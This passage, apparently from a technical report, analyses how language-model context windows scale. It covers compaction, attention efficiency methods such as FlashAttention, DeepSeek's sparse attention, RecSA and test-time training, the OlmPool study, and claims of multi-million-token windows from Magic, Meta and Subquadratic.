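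How much this saves depends on the task. A question about one clause might need only a search and a short call. Checking every pair of clauses would take more computation than reading the whole contract at once. If the contract were split into ten parts of 100,000 tokens, the model would need a separate call for each of the 45 pairs of parts. It would read nine million tokens in total and make almost twice as many comparisons as a single pass. But the largest cache would be only a fifth as big, so the method could work when a single pass wouldn't fit in memory.

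### Compaction and repeated summaries

Agents often use compaction instead. When the window is nearly full, the model summarizes the work so far, the software deletes the older text, and the agent continues from the summary. People also do this by hand. The Hacker News user whom Willison credits with the term "context rot" described regularly summarizing a chat and starting a new one with the summary.

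Compaction saves money even when a longer window is available. If an agent reads and writes about a million tokens in a million-token window, the average new token has half a million tokens before it. If the agent instead compacts its context each time it reaches 128,000 tokens, the average is about 64,000 plus the summary, so the chips read roughly an eighth as much cached data. On Llama's figures, the cache's maximum size falls from 516 GB to 66 GB.

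Zhang objects that every summary loses information, and that an agent has to decide what to delete before it knows what it will need. In the example above, the agent would have to compact about eight times. If each summary had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail would survive all eight only 43 per cent of the time. In practice the losses would probably be uneven, since a detail important enough to survive the first summary is more likely to survive the next. A summary may also record which design the agent chose but not why it rejected the others, and the agent might later try one of them again.

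Saving the deleted text outside the window helps, and Zhang notes that Anthropic's system for running agents does this. But the agent has to realise that something is missing before it can look it up. Zhang, who has worked on attention for million-token contexts, considers this problem the best argument for longer windows, because they let an agent summarise less often.

A related objection is that written summaries may not capture tacit knowledge, the know-how that an experienced worker has trouble putting into words. Epoch AI accepts this, and suggests that a model could use its idle time to work through recent experience and write better notes. Alternatively, a compact KV cache could be trained to represent the experience directly, without turning it into text. Either method would let a model do more with the same context window, but Epoch AI offers both only as ideas that might work.

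Zhang's evidence for longer windows is MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with a one-million-token window. It wrote a complete compiler in 4.3 hours, using 672 calls to software tools, and passed all 233 hidden tests. In another session it worked for 11.5 hours on a video editor. Zhang says aggressive compression would have made such long sessions impossible. But neither example includes a comparison with the same model doing the same work with a smaller window and regular summaries. Xiaomi also says the model managed its own memory, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the long window and how much from the model's choices about what to keep in it.

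## Experiments with cheaper attention and memory

A developer can change the model so that each token of context takes less memory or arithmetic, instead of working around a short window. Most methods researchers have tried reduce the memory or arithmetic by a constant factor. A few change how these grow with context length, which matters more beyond a million tokens, but so far their results come from small models or from measures that don't require exact recall.

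### What a tenfold saving buys

Once attention dominates, the arithmetic for reading a prompt of n tokens with full attention is roughly c·n², where c depends on the model's dimensions. With a budget of B operations, the longest affordable prompt is

n = √(B / c)

If processing n tokens takes compute proportional to cn², a method that makes c ten times smaller increases n by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, for the same compute. A developer limited to one million tokens could then process 3.2 million, and reaching ten million would require making c a hundred times smaller. If compute grew more slowly than n², the same reduction in c would allow a larger increase in n.

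| Growth of the arithmetic | Length after a tenfold saving, starting from 1 million tokens | Cost of making the text ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 3.2 million | 100x |
| n log n | 8.6 million | 12x |
| n | 10 million | 10x |

The square root applies only to reading a whole prompt. The KV cache and the arithmetic for a single new token grow in proportion to the length, so a tenfold reduction in either allows ten times the length.

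### Rescaling position codes

Attention on its own takes no account of word order, so a model needs some code for where each token is. Most models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each query (the list of numbers a token uses to search the earlier text) and each key into pairs of numbers, and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, the result depends only on how far apart the two tokens are. For pair i, counting from zero, in a head of size d, two tokens that are Δ positions apart differ by the angle

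Δ · b^(−2i/d)

where b is a constant called the base. The first pair turns quickly and the last very slowly. With a base of 10,000 and a head size of 128, the last pair needs about 54,000 tokens for one full turn. A model trained on texts of 4,000 tokens has seen only 7 per cent of that turn, and longer distances produce angles that it never met in training.

The simplest remedy divides every position by the same number. Dividing by eight fits 32,000 tokens into the range of positions normally used for 4,000, but it also puts neighbouring tokens closer together, which makes their order harder to distinguish. YaRN avoids this by slowing only the pairs that already rotate slowly. Raising the base, as Xiong and colleagues did in Llama 2, has a similar effect. Dual Chunk Attention, used in Alibaba's million-token models, cuts the text into chunks and renumbers the positions so that no distance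 exceeds those seen in training.

These methods let a model accept longer text, but they don't reduce the computation that attention requires, and the model may still use the text badly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Sparse Attention*, tested YaRN and Dual Chunk Attention on Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. At one million tokens, the model scored 1.6 out of 100 on RULER with YaRN and 40.0 with Dual Chunk Attention. The researchers were promoting their own method, but extending a model's context 32-fold is a severe test for any rescaling scheme. Developers usually also train models on long texts. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally one million.

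### Faster exact attention

FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers published in 2022, gives the same result as ordinary attention but uses the chip more efficiently. A simple implementation of attention writes the scores for all pairs of tokens to memory before using any of them. With a million tokens, each head in each layer has a trillion scores, which take up 2 TB at two bytes each. FlashAttention instead loads a small block of queries, keys and values into the chip's fast on-board memory, calculates the scores for that block, adds their contribution to a running result and discards them.

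Attention weights have to add up to one, so computing them seems to require all the scores at once. FlashAttention avoids this by keeping the largest score so far and a running sum, and rescaling the earlier result whenever they change. The temporary memory then grows with the sequence length n instead of n². The model still compares every pair of tokens, and the KV cache stays the same size. In the original experiments, GPT-2 trained about three times as fast on sequences of 1,000 tokens. FlashAttention has since become standard, so newer methods have to beat it rather than the simple program.

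Ring Attention, published by researchers at Berkeley in 2023, spreads exact attention over many chips. Each chip holds one stretch of the text, so the maximum length grows in proportion to the number of chips. The chips pass their keys and values around a ring, and each one works on the block it has while the next is arriving. After a full circuit, every query has been compared with every key. But ten times as much text requires a hundred times as much attention arithmetic, so even with ten times as many chips the job takes ten times as long. In 2024 the same group used the method to train a seven-billion-parameter model on sequences of a million tokens.

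Compressing the cache makes it easier to split a text across chips. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each chip in V4's training first passes its last few uncompressed entries to the next chip, because a group of tokens may straddle the boundary between them. All the chips then collect one another's compressed entries, which are few enough to share in full.

### Smaller caches

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 query heads but only 8 KV heads, which cuts its cache to a sixteenth of the size, from 8.3 TB to 516 GB for a million tokens. The amount of computation hardly changes, since each query head still makes its own comparisons. But the heads in a group can't keep different information about the same token.

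DeepSeek's latent attention, introduced in 2024, stores one short list of numbers per token in each layer, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values for all its heads. DeepSeek estimates that V4's cache is about 2 per cent the size of a common grouped-attention cache and about 10 per cent the size of V3.2's, which implies that V3.2's latent cache is about a fifth the size of the grouped one. Some of that saving may come from storing each number in fewer bytes.

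*Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) distinguishes latent attention, which makes each cache entry smaller but keeps roughly one entry per token, from V4's compression, which also reduces the number of entries. In both cases the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

### Sparse attention

Sparse attention methods differ in how they choose which comparisons to keep. LongNet, which Microsoft researchers published in 2023, uses a fixed pattern. Each token attends to everything in a short stretch around it and to an increasingly sparse sample of longer stretches, so the total arithmetic grows only in proportion to sequence length. The researchers timed LongNet on sequences of up to a billion tokens, but they measured how well it predicted text only on sequences of up to about 32,000 tokens. Because the pattern ignores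 the content of the text, it may skip the one token that matters.

Later methods choose which text to attend to based on its content. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention (2025) combines summaries of all the earlier blocks, the full tokens of the few blocks that seem most relevant, and a sliding window over the most recent tokens. DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model with this method from the start. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model retrieved the hidden information at every position in texts of 64,000 tokens. Attention ran up to nine times as fast as full attention when processing texts of that length.

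DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which V3.2 uses, selects single tokens instead of blocks. A small, cheap component called the lightning indexer scores every earlier token, and the main attention reads only the highest-scoring ones. V4 applies the same idea to a compressed cache, in layers of two alternating kinds:

- In one kind, the model merges the text into one entry for every 4 tokens. The indexer scores all the entries, and the larger model, V4-Pro, then reads the best 1,024.
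- In the other kind, the model merges 128 tokens into each entry and reads all the entries without selecting.

At one million tokens, the first kind of layer reads 0.4 per cent of its 250,000 entries, while the second reads about 7,800 very coarse ones. Both kinds also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed. The drawback of V4's design is that no layer reads the exact text before those 128 tokens.

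The loss of detail does not prevent good retrieval. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro scored 83.5 on MRCR at one million tokens, against 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 25.9 per cent on the eight-needle version discussed earlier, so DeepSeek probably used an easier mix of problems, and the two sets of scores can't be compared. V4-Pro's accuracy was stable up to 128,000 tokens and declined visibly after that. Reasoning again made a large difference, as the same model scored 44.7 with it switched off.

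### Why the indexer is still quadratic

The indexer can't know which entries matter until it has scored them all. For each new token, V4's indexer gives every earlier compressed entry s the score

I_s = Σ_h w_h · max(0, q_h · k_s)

where k_s is a short key for the entry, q_h is the new token's query in indexer head h, and w_h is that head's weight. A token with n tokens before it needs n/4 of these scores. For a prompt of n tokens, the total is about n²/8 in each such layer. Compression has reduced the constant, and the 4-bit numbers in the indexer make each score cheaper, but a text ten times as long still needs a hundred times as many scores.

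V4-Pro's published dimensions allow an estimate of the arithmetic per new token. The indexer has 64 heads of size 128 and runs in about 30 of the 61 layers, so it performs roughly 123,000 operations for each token of context. The layers with 128-token entries add about 63,000.

| Context (tokens) | Fixed work (billion operations) | Indexer | 128-token entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 108 | 12 | 6 | 127 |
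| 1,000,000 | 108 | 123 | 63 | 294 |
| 10,000,000 | 108 | 1,229 | 635 | 1,972 |

DeepSeek claims that V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of V3.2's arithmetic at one million tokens. The total is consistent with this claim if V3.2's indexer has the same dimensions as V4-Pro's but scores every token in all 61 layers, since V3.2 would then need about 1.1 trillion operations.

At one million tokens, choosing which parts of the text to read takes more arithmetic than the fixed work, which doesn't depend on the text's length. At ten million, it takes over ten times as much as the fixed work. Reading a full prompt of ten million tokens would take about 52 times as much arithmetic as reading one of one million. If the developer spends the same amount of arithmetic on a full prompt as with V3.2, the saving over V3.2 allows a prompt only about twice as long.

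The constant factors are still big enough to matter. V4-Pro would need 2 trillion operations for each new token at a context of ten million tokens, while Llama 3.1 405B needs 9 trillion at one million. Arithmetic alone therefore probably doesn't explain the million-token limit of a model like V4.

### Searching a tree instead of a list

Searching in stages can slow the growth of the indexer's computation. Wang and colleagues' method, RecSA, groups every 16 tokens under a node with one summary key and one summary value, then groups every 16 of those nodes under a higher node, and so on. For each query, RecSA starts with the top nodes, keeps the 256 that match best, searches only their children, and repeats this until it reaches single tokens. The rejected nodes still contribute to the result through their summaries.

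Each level has at most 4,096 candidates, and making the text 16 times as long adds one level. The next table compares how many scores one layer computes for each new token.

| Context (tokens) | Every token (V3.2) | Every 4-token entry (V4) | Tree search (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 65,536 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 12,288 |
| 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 4,194,304 | 16,384 |

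RecSA also solves the position problem by numbering the candidates at each level from zero. The distances can't exceed 4,095, however long the text is, so the model uses only angles that occurred in training. After further training on only 620 million tokens, in sequences of at most 32,000, Qwen3-4B with RecSA scored 60.5 on RULER at one million tokens, compared with 40.0 with Dual Chunk Attention. At 524,000 tokens on one Nvidia H200 chip, it processed a prompt 3.2 times as fast as with FlashAttention and generated text 3.8 times as fast.

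These results are promising, but a score of 60.5 on fairly simple tasks is far from reliable. If the summary of a long stretch of text obscures the one phrase that matters, the search never reaches it. The method also makes the cache about 7 per cent larger, because the tree has to be stored, and at one million tokens Wang and colleagues had to keep the exact tokens in ordinary memory outside the chip. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a large model.

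Other researchers are also trying to reduce this cost. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the model specifies which parts of the context to use, and V4-Flash's indexer then scans only those. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* lists a "Hierarchical Sparse Indexer" among that model's components, so DeepSeek also seems to be moving towards searching in stages.

### Recurrent models and hybrids

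A recurrent model has no growing cache. It keeps a fixed amount of memory, called the state, and updates it after every token. Linear attention is the simplest modern form. Each head stores a matrix S and adds the product of the new token's value v and key k:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t · k_tᵀ

The model reads from this memory by multiplying S by the query, which returns a blend of the values whose keys resemble the query. The amount of computation per token is the same at position 100 and at position ten million.

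But the state is small. A head of size 128 has a state of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as the ordinary cache holds for 64 tokens. As more associations go into the same matrix, they start to interfere with each other. Mamba 2 lets old information fade to make room. Gated DeltaNet does too, and it also erases the old value stored under a key before writing a new one.

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) compared several of these designs on a simple needle test. Every model except the one with full attention throughout had sliding-window layers that covered the last 8,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows the paper's own method, which the next part describes.

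| Input (tokens) | Share of the text in the window | Full attention | One full layer in six | Mamba 2 | Gated DeltaNet | TTT-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 93% | 49% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 88% | 26% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 69% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 21% | 7% | 7% | 6% |

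The scores in the last three columns almost equal the share of the text that fits in the window. This suggests that those models found the needle when it was among the last 8,000 tokens and almost never otherwise, and that their state kept almost no information that could answer the question.

The researchers were comparing rivals with their own method, though they used the official code for the recurrent models and consulted its developers. All the models were small, and larger ones may do better. Developers of large models usually keep some full-attention layers as a precaution. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) has one for every three linear layers, and Moonshot reports up to 75 per cent less cache and up to six times faster generation at one million tokens. The remaining full-attention layers preserve recall, but their arithmetic still grows with the square of the context length. A hybrid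 with full attention in a quarter of its layers does about a quarter of the attention arithmetic, so it can handle about twice the length for the same amount of arithmetic.

### Writing the context into the weights

Test-time training stores the context in the model's own parameters. Ordinarily, a model's parameters stay fixed after training. Here, the model continues to train on the text it is reading. TTT-E2E, the method of Tandon and colleagues, does this in blocks of about 1,000 tokens:

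1. The model reads a block and predicts each token in it from the tokens before.
2. It compares the predictions with the actual text and calculates the loss.
3. It adjusts some of its parameters slightly to reduce that loss, then goes on to the next block.

If W_i stands for the adjustable parameters after block i, the update is

W_i = W_(i−1) − η · ∇ℓ_i(W_(i−1))

where ℓ_i is the average loss on the block, ∇ℓ_i is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A sliding window of 8,000 tokens handles the recent text. Only the last quarter of the model's layers change, and each of these has a second, frozen part so that the model doesn't overwrite what it learned in its original training.

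Continuing to train an ordinary model helped very little in a small trial, so the researchers prepared the model for the updates during its original training. They ran the updates on each practice text, then adjusted the starting parameters to minimize the loss after the updates. This requires taking the gradient of a gradient, which standard FlashAttention doesn't support. As a result, training on sequences of 8,000 tokens is 3.4 times slower, according to NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory*, a post about the same research.

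With three billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, TTT-E2E predicted text with a lower loss than full attention. Its advantage stayed about the same as the context grew, while Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet fell behind. But most of the advantage came from tokens early in the text, and TTT-E2E and full attention were almost equal near the end of the window. In a separate test on a smaller model, TTT-E2E also lowered the loss by 0.018 nats at only 8,000 tokens, so part of its advantage does not depend on long contexts.

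It retrieved as poorly as the recurrent models, scoring 6 per cent at 128,000 tokens against 99 per cent for full attention. A model can thus have a lower average loss than another and still be unable to repeat a number it has read, an example of the gap between prediction and use described earlier. The researchers accept this trade-off and compare the method to a person who remembers the ideas of a lecture but not its first word. However, some tasks, such as checking a contract, require the exact words.

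The most quoted result for TTT-E2E is a 35-fold speed-up in running time over full attention at two million tokens, measured with a three-billion-parameter model on an H100 chip. The published loss and needle results stop at 128,000 tokens, where the speed-up was 2.7-fold. Two million tokens is about 16 times as long. Because full attention slows down in proportion to length and TTT-E2E takes the same time per token at any length, the speed-up should grow by somewhat less than 16 times, and it grew 13-fold. The 35-fold figure is good evidence that TTT-E2E stays fast at two million tokens, but it doesn't show whether the model remembers anything useful from them.

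It's also uncertain whether the compute per token can stay constant. In a 24-layer model, updating only the last one or three layers didn't keep pace with full attention as the context grew, but updating the last six did. The researchers note that much longer contexts might require updating a different number of layers. If storage has to grow with the text, so will the compute per token. *Test-Time Training Done Right* reports a related method running on more than a million tokens, but the task was generating new views of a scene from a set of pictures, not reading text.

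### Constant factors and growth rates

The families differ in how the computation needed to read a text and the memory needed to store it grow with the text's length n.

| Family | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Position rescaling | n², unchanged | n, unchanged |
| FlashAttention and Ring Attention | n², faster or spread over more chips | n, spread over more chips with Ring Attention |
| Grouped and latent attention | n² | n, smaller constant |
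| Indexed sparse attention (V3.2, V4) | n², smaller constant | n, smaller constant in V4 |
| Hybrids with some full-attention layers | n², smaller constant | n, smaller constant |
| Tree search (RecSA) | n log n | n, slightly larger |
| Fixed sparse patterns (LongNet) | n | n |
| Recurrent and sliding-window layers only | n | constant |
| Test-time training (TTT-E2E) | n | constant |

Only the methods in the upper five rows have good results in large models. Developers can combine them, and their savings multiply. DeepSeek's V4 models use several at once. Of the four methods that change how fast the arithmetic grows, RecSA has the best evidence of recall at a million tokens, though it comes from one small model.

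### Ai2's OlmPool study

Design changes that save compute or memory can look harmless on short texts but damage a model's use of long ones. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues at Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and Carnegie Mellon University tested this in *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026). They trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with seven to eight billion parameters. All the models trained on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then received the same context-extension training on ten billion more tokens, in sequences of 64,000. The project used about 170,000 H100 GPU-hours.

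The models differed mainly in four choices, each of which at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families has made:

- *Normalisation.* Some models rescale queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. This keeps training stable, but earlier research suggests that it also makes attention less sharply focused.
- *Grouped-query attention.* The usual version shares 8 KV heads among 32 query heads.
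- *Sliding windows.* Three layers in four see only the nearest 4,096 tokens.
- *Short initial training.* The model first trains on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192.

After the extension, the researchers tested the models at 32,000 tokens on HELMET, a collection of tasks that includes retrieval, question answering and learning from examples in the prompt. The scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, so the worst design scored 47 per cent lower than the best.

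Most of the choices lowered scores only slightly on their own. Sliding windows lowered the score by about 1 point in a model without grouped attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it. Normalisation had the largest effect by itself. Removing it from the Olmo design, along with a related change to the order of operations, added 6 points. The number of the four choices a model had was the best single predictor of its score, explaining 67 per cent of the variation.

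More training didn't fix the weak designs. The worst one still scored lower after extension training on 50 billion tokens than the Llama design did after one billion. The ranking of three designs also stayed the same when the researchers extended them with YaRN instead. Grouped attention and sliding windows are among the most common ways to shrink the cache, so a developer who adopts both may save memory but end up with a model that is harder to extend.

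### What short tests can predict

Measurements on short texts did little to predict which models would do well on long ones, which is the study's most important result for forecasting. The next table shows how much of the variation in final HELMET scores each measure explained.

| Measure | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of the initial training | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of the long-context extension | 0.06 |
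| Average of 16 standard short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| Prediction of Wikipedia text (the best of 11 text samples) | 0.39 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, before the extension | 0.32 |
| Number of the four choices present | 0.67 |

Even the loss on long training sequences was nearly useless as a predictor, which agrees with the needle results for TTT-E2E. In an earlier version of the paper, Bertsch and colleagues wrote more cautiously that short-context measures are "not always predictive", and the evidence supports that wording better. The 26 models all had nearly the same short-context ability, so differences in it couldn't explain much. Among models of very different quality, those that do better on short texts will often do better on long texts too. But the study does rule out using short tests to choose between similar designs, which is the choice a developer faces before a large training run.

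Small experiments can still help if they include the step that extends a model to long contexts. Bertsch and colleagues extended two designs after 70 billion, 140 billion, 280 billion and two trillion tokens of initial training. The same design did better every time, although the gap was smaller at 70 billion. A developer could therefore stop a training run early, extend the model to long texts and test it before paying for the full run.

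The size of the small run also matters. Tandon and colleagues found that TTT-E2E's advantage over full attention shrank as models grew to about 760 million parameters, and then shrank much more slowly. The pattern was similar as the training data grew to about 48 billion tokens. A forecast based only on the smallest models would have been that the advantage would soon disappear. With an older training dataset, the advantage did keep shrinking slightly beyond that point, so the apparent trend depended on the data as well as the method.

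Forecasting from one design to another is even harder. OlmPool trained its models on sequences of at most 64,000 tokens, and its main results are for 32,000, a thirtieth of a modern window. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has at least three of the four features that OlmPool counts against a model. It normalises its queries and keys, starts training on sequences of 4,000 tokens, and shares a single KV head among all its query heads, the most extreme form of grouping. Yet it scored 83.5 on MRCR at one million tokens.

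One possible reason is a small addition to V4's attention, a learned term that lets a head give almost no weight to any token. Attention weights normally have to add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and many models put it on the first few tokens. In OlmPool, models with normalisation did this less and also did worse on long texts. V4's added term may remove the problem. V4 was also trained on more than 200 times as much text, with sequences of up to a million tokens, so its result doesn't show which difference was responsible. Still, OlmPool's count would have predicted poor long-context performance from V4-Pro.

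## Products announced as leaps beyond one million tokens

Between 2024 and the end of 2026, Meta and five much smaller companies announced models with windows of 4 to 100 million tokens.

| Announced | Model | Developer | Claimed window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | LTM-2-mini | Magic | 100 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 10 million |
| May 2026 | SubQ | Subquadratic | 12 million |
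| July 2026 | Protea | Refiant AI | 10 million |
| August 2026 | Pokee-Isaac | Pokee AI | 10 million |
| October 2026 | Fern | Mirendil | 10 million |
| December 2026 | SubQ Savant | Subquadratic | 4 million |

The first model announced had the largest claimed context window, more than eight times the size of any later model's. Most of the evidence for these windows comes from the companies themselves.

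### Magic's 100 million tokens

Magic supported its claim for LTM-2-mini with HashHop, a test it designed itself. According to The Decoder, the model reads a long list of paired hashes, which are random strings of characters, and has to complete a pair chosen at random. In a harder version, it has to follow a chain of several pairs. The model can't guess or summarise random strings, so it has to store nearly everything it reads. In that respect, HashHop is harder than finding one out-of-place sentence in a collection of essays.

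Magic's *100M Token Context Windows* reports perfect recall up to 32 million tokens for chains of one to six links, 95 per cent at 50 million tokens, and between 85 and 95 per cent at 100 million. Every score is a multiple of five, so each test may have had only 20 questions. The scores are good evidence that the architecture can hold and look up that much information. But Magic trained the model on hashes, so they are weak evidence that a model built on this architecture could follow a novel or a large program.

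Magic also said that at 100 million tokens, its method needed about a thousandth of the arithmetic that Llama 3.1 405B's attention would need for each new token. Given Llama's dimensions, that would be about 0.8 trillion operations, roughly what Llama uses to apply its parameters to each token regardless of the text's length. More strikingly, Magic said that one user's context would need a small fraction of an H100's memory. Even the whole chip would provide only 800 bytes per token, whereas Llama needs about 516,000 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about 5,000.

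Magic does not appear to have released LTM-2-mini, so these figures remain its own.

### Llama 4 Scout

Meta let anyone download Llama 4 Scout, so outsiders could test its claim from the first day. Outside testing gave the 80 per cent length of about 464 tokens described earlier. In Epoch AI's table, Llama 4 Maverick, released on the same day with a window of one million tokens, had an 80 per cent length of 474. Llama 3.3 70B, released four months earlier with a window of about 130,000, had one of 687. These differences are well within the noise, so Scout's window, 77 times as long as Llama 3.3's, brought no measurable gain in usable context.

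The figure means only that Scout scored below 80 per cent at most of the lengths tested, not that it could use nothing after the first page. The tests stopped far short of ten million tokens, but a model that performs poorly on ordinary inputs is unlikely to do better on extremely long ones.

### Subquadratic's twelve million tokens

Subquadratic, a Miami start-up with $29 million in seed funding, announced its first model on 5 May 2026. In *Introducing SubQ*, the company's chief executive, Dangel (2026), called it the first language model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. The product, SubQ 1M-Preview, was available in a private beta, but Dangel described the context window of twelve million tokens as a "research result". He also wrote that 50 million tokens would fundamentally change what people could build.

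Some of his comparisons were selective. He compared SubQ with Claude Opus 4.6 on RULER at 128,000 tokens (95.6 against 94.8 per cent) and on a programming test, but switched to Opus 4.7 for MRCR. The production version of SubQ scored 65.9 on MRCR, about twice Opus 4.7's 32.2 but well below the 78.3 that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6 at one million tokens. A research version scored 83. Dangel said that a third party had verified the production version's score, but did not claim this for the research version's.

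He also wrote that the new attention needed 63 per cent less computation than FlashAttention and ran 52 times as fast. Cutting computation by 63 per cent reduces it by a factor of 2.7. The company later published a factor of 64.5 at one million tokens, so he may have meant 63 times less.

The evidence for twelve million tokens came in June, in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues hid a random identifier in ordinary text and asked the model to return it. With 50 samples at each length, they report 100 per cent accuracy at one and two million tokens and 98 per cent at six and twelve million, although the chart's caption gives 100 per cent at all four lengths. A score of 98 per cent on 50 samples means one miss, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 89 to nearly 100 per cent. A random identifier also stands out from prose far more than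 a contract clause would.

Retrieval at these lengths is still an achievement, because most of the long-context training used texts of one million tokens and the rest used two million. The model had apparently learned to retrieve from texts several times longer than those it had trained on. But Ramirez and colleagues say that longer pretraining let them reach twelve million tokens with "less" fine-tuning on super-long texts, which suggests that they did some.

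### How Subquadratic Sparse Attention works

Subquadratic calls its method Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA). As in DeepSeek Sparse Attention, each token attends to a small set of earlier positions, which the model chooses by their content. The work of DeepSeek's indexer still grows with the square of the context length, but Ramirez and colleagues make the unusual claim that in SSA, selecting, fetching and attending each take work proportional to the length. Subquadratic has not explained the mechanism behind this, which they say is outside the scope of their report.

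The company's figures suggest that SSA lets each token attend to a fixed number of positions, about 16,000 (or about half that, depending on how the company counts pairs). At twelve million tokens, SSA attends to 0.13 per cent of token pairs, and 0.13 per cent of twelve million is about 16,000. The 64.5-fold saving at one million tokens gives nearly the same number. The 0.13 per cent figure also implies a saving of about 770-fold at twelve million tokens, though the company calls it "nearly" 1,000.

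With a fixed budget, reading takes little computation, but the model still has to find the right 16,000 positions among twelve million without looking at each one. Subquadratic keeps this step secret, and its comparison with DeepSeek doesn't explain it. The table gives the company's estimates, in trillions of operations, for one layer of a design like DeepSeek's V3.2 and one layer of SSA reading the same number of tokens.

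| Prompt (tokens) | DeepSeek's indexer | Reading the selected tokens | SSA, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 156 | 71 | 71 |
| 1 million | 9,130 | 568 | 568 |
| 12 million | 1,298,500 | 6,820 | 6,820 |

The last two columns are identical, here and at every other length in the report. The comparison therefore counts SSA's selection as no work, or too little to show after rounding. It correctly shows how much work an indexer takes (190 times as much as the attention it serves, at twelve million tokens), but Subquadratic would need to demonstrate that SSA's selection takes as little as the comparison assumes. The comparison also uses DeepSeek's V3.2, while V4 already scores a quarter as many entries.

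Measurements of running time are better evidence. Ramirez and colleagues report that on an H100, SSA is as fast as FlashAttention-2 at about 16,000 tokens and 56 times as fast at one million, taking 0.97 seconds for one layer instead of 54. If the time for full attention grows with n² and the time for SSA with n, the speedup should grow 64-fold over that range. The measured 56-fold growth is close and implies that SSA's time rises roughly as n^1.03. These times could still include a small quadratic term that would dominate at 50 million tokens.

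The speed-up also applies only to attention, so the whole model speeds up by less.

### Outside tests and criticism

Subquadratic hired Appen, a company that evaluates other companies' models. *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) confirmed the 56-fold speed-up at one million tokens. A month later, *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) assessed the next version on retrieval, programming, business tasks and graduate-level questions. Appen's involvement makes it much less likely that the speed is invented. But Subquadratic paid for the work, and tests of speed and accuracy can't show how the selection works.

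The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* said Appen's results supported many of Subquadratic's claims, and added some cautions. Tens of thousands of people had joined the waiting list, but only a handful had access. The company says one long-context test cost $8 on SubQ and about $2,600 on Anthropic's top model. The article describes SubQ's programming score of 89.7 per cent as close to those of the best models. Ramirez and colleagues specify that this is a "pass@4" score, which counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

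SubQ was also built from someone else's model. Ramirez and colleagues took an open-weight model with a 262,000-token window, replaced its attention mechanism, and extended the window in stages with YaRN. This is a reasonable approach, but Dangel had described "a ground-up redesign of how attention works", which a reader could easily have taken to mean an entirely new model.

Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Next Web that Subquadratic may have built something real and useful, but that public evidence didn't yet show it had solved quadratic attention. In a post collected by backlist on the day of the launch, he had asked why the company would stop at twelve million tokens if the compute it needed really grew so slowly with text length. Ramirez and colleagues offer a partial answer. Reducing the compute needed for attention doesn't remove the memory needed for the rest of the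 training run, and above about eight million tokens some numbers became too small for the model's 16-bit format. Depue's question is still reasonable, since a text ten times longer should need only about ten times as much compute.

In June, the company stopped reporting MRCR, the test on which it had compared its model with Opus 4.7. Ramirez and colleagues say that versions of the model with higher MRCR scores were often worse at real tasks, such as analysing contracts, though the team scored those tasks itself. They may well be right, since Opus 4.7 also did badly on MRCR and well on other long tasks. But outsiders now have no multi-needle score for the new version at a million tokens. The report gives a RULER score only at 128,000 tokens, where it was 99.12 per cent.

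### SubQ Savant

In June, Subquadratic planned to release models with windows of 2 to 12 million tokens later in the year. On 2 December it released Savant, which has a window of 4 million. *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that Savant scores 92.6 per cent on RULER at the full 4 million tokens. The score covers all 13 of RULER's tasks, which makes it a far more demanding result than finding one identifier.

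But the company published only the average. A model that was perfect on twelve of the thirteen tasks and failed the other completely would score 92.3 per cent. Savant's result could therefore reflect slight weakness on every task or near-total failure on one.

Unlike its predecessor, Savant is on general sale. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* gives a price of $0.10 per million input tokens, so a full prompt of four million tokens costs 40 cents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens. Savant's low price removes the usual reason for not filling a long context window, though it doesn't prove that the model is cheap to run, since a start-up may sell at a loss to win customers.

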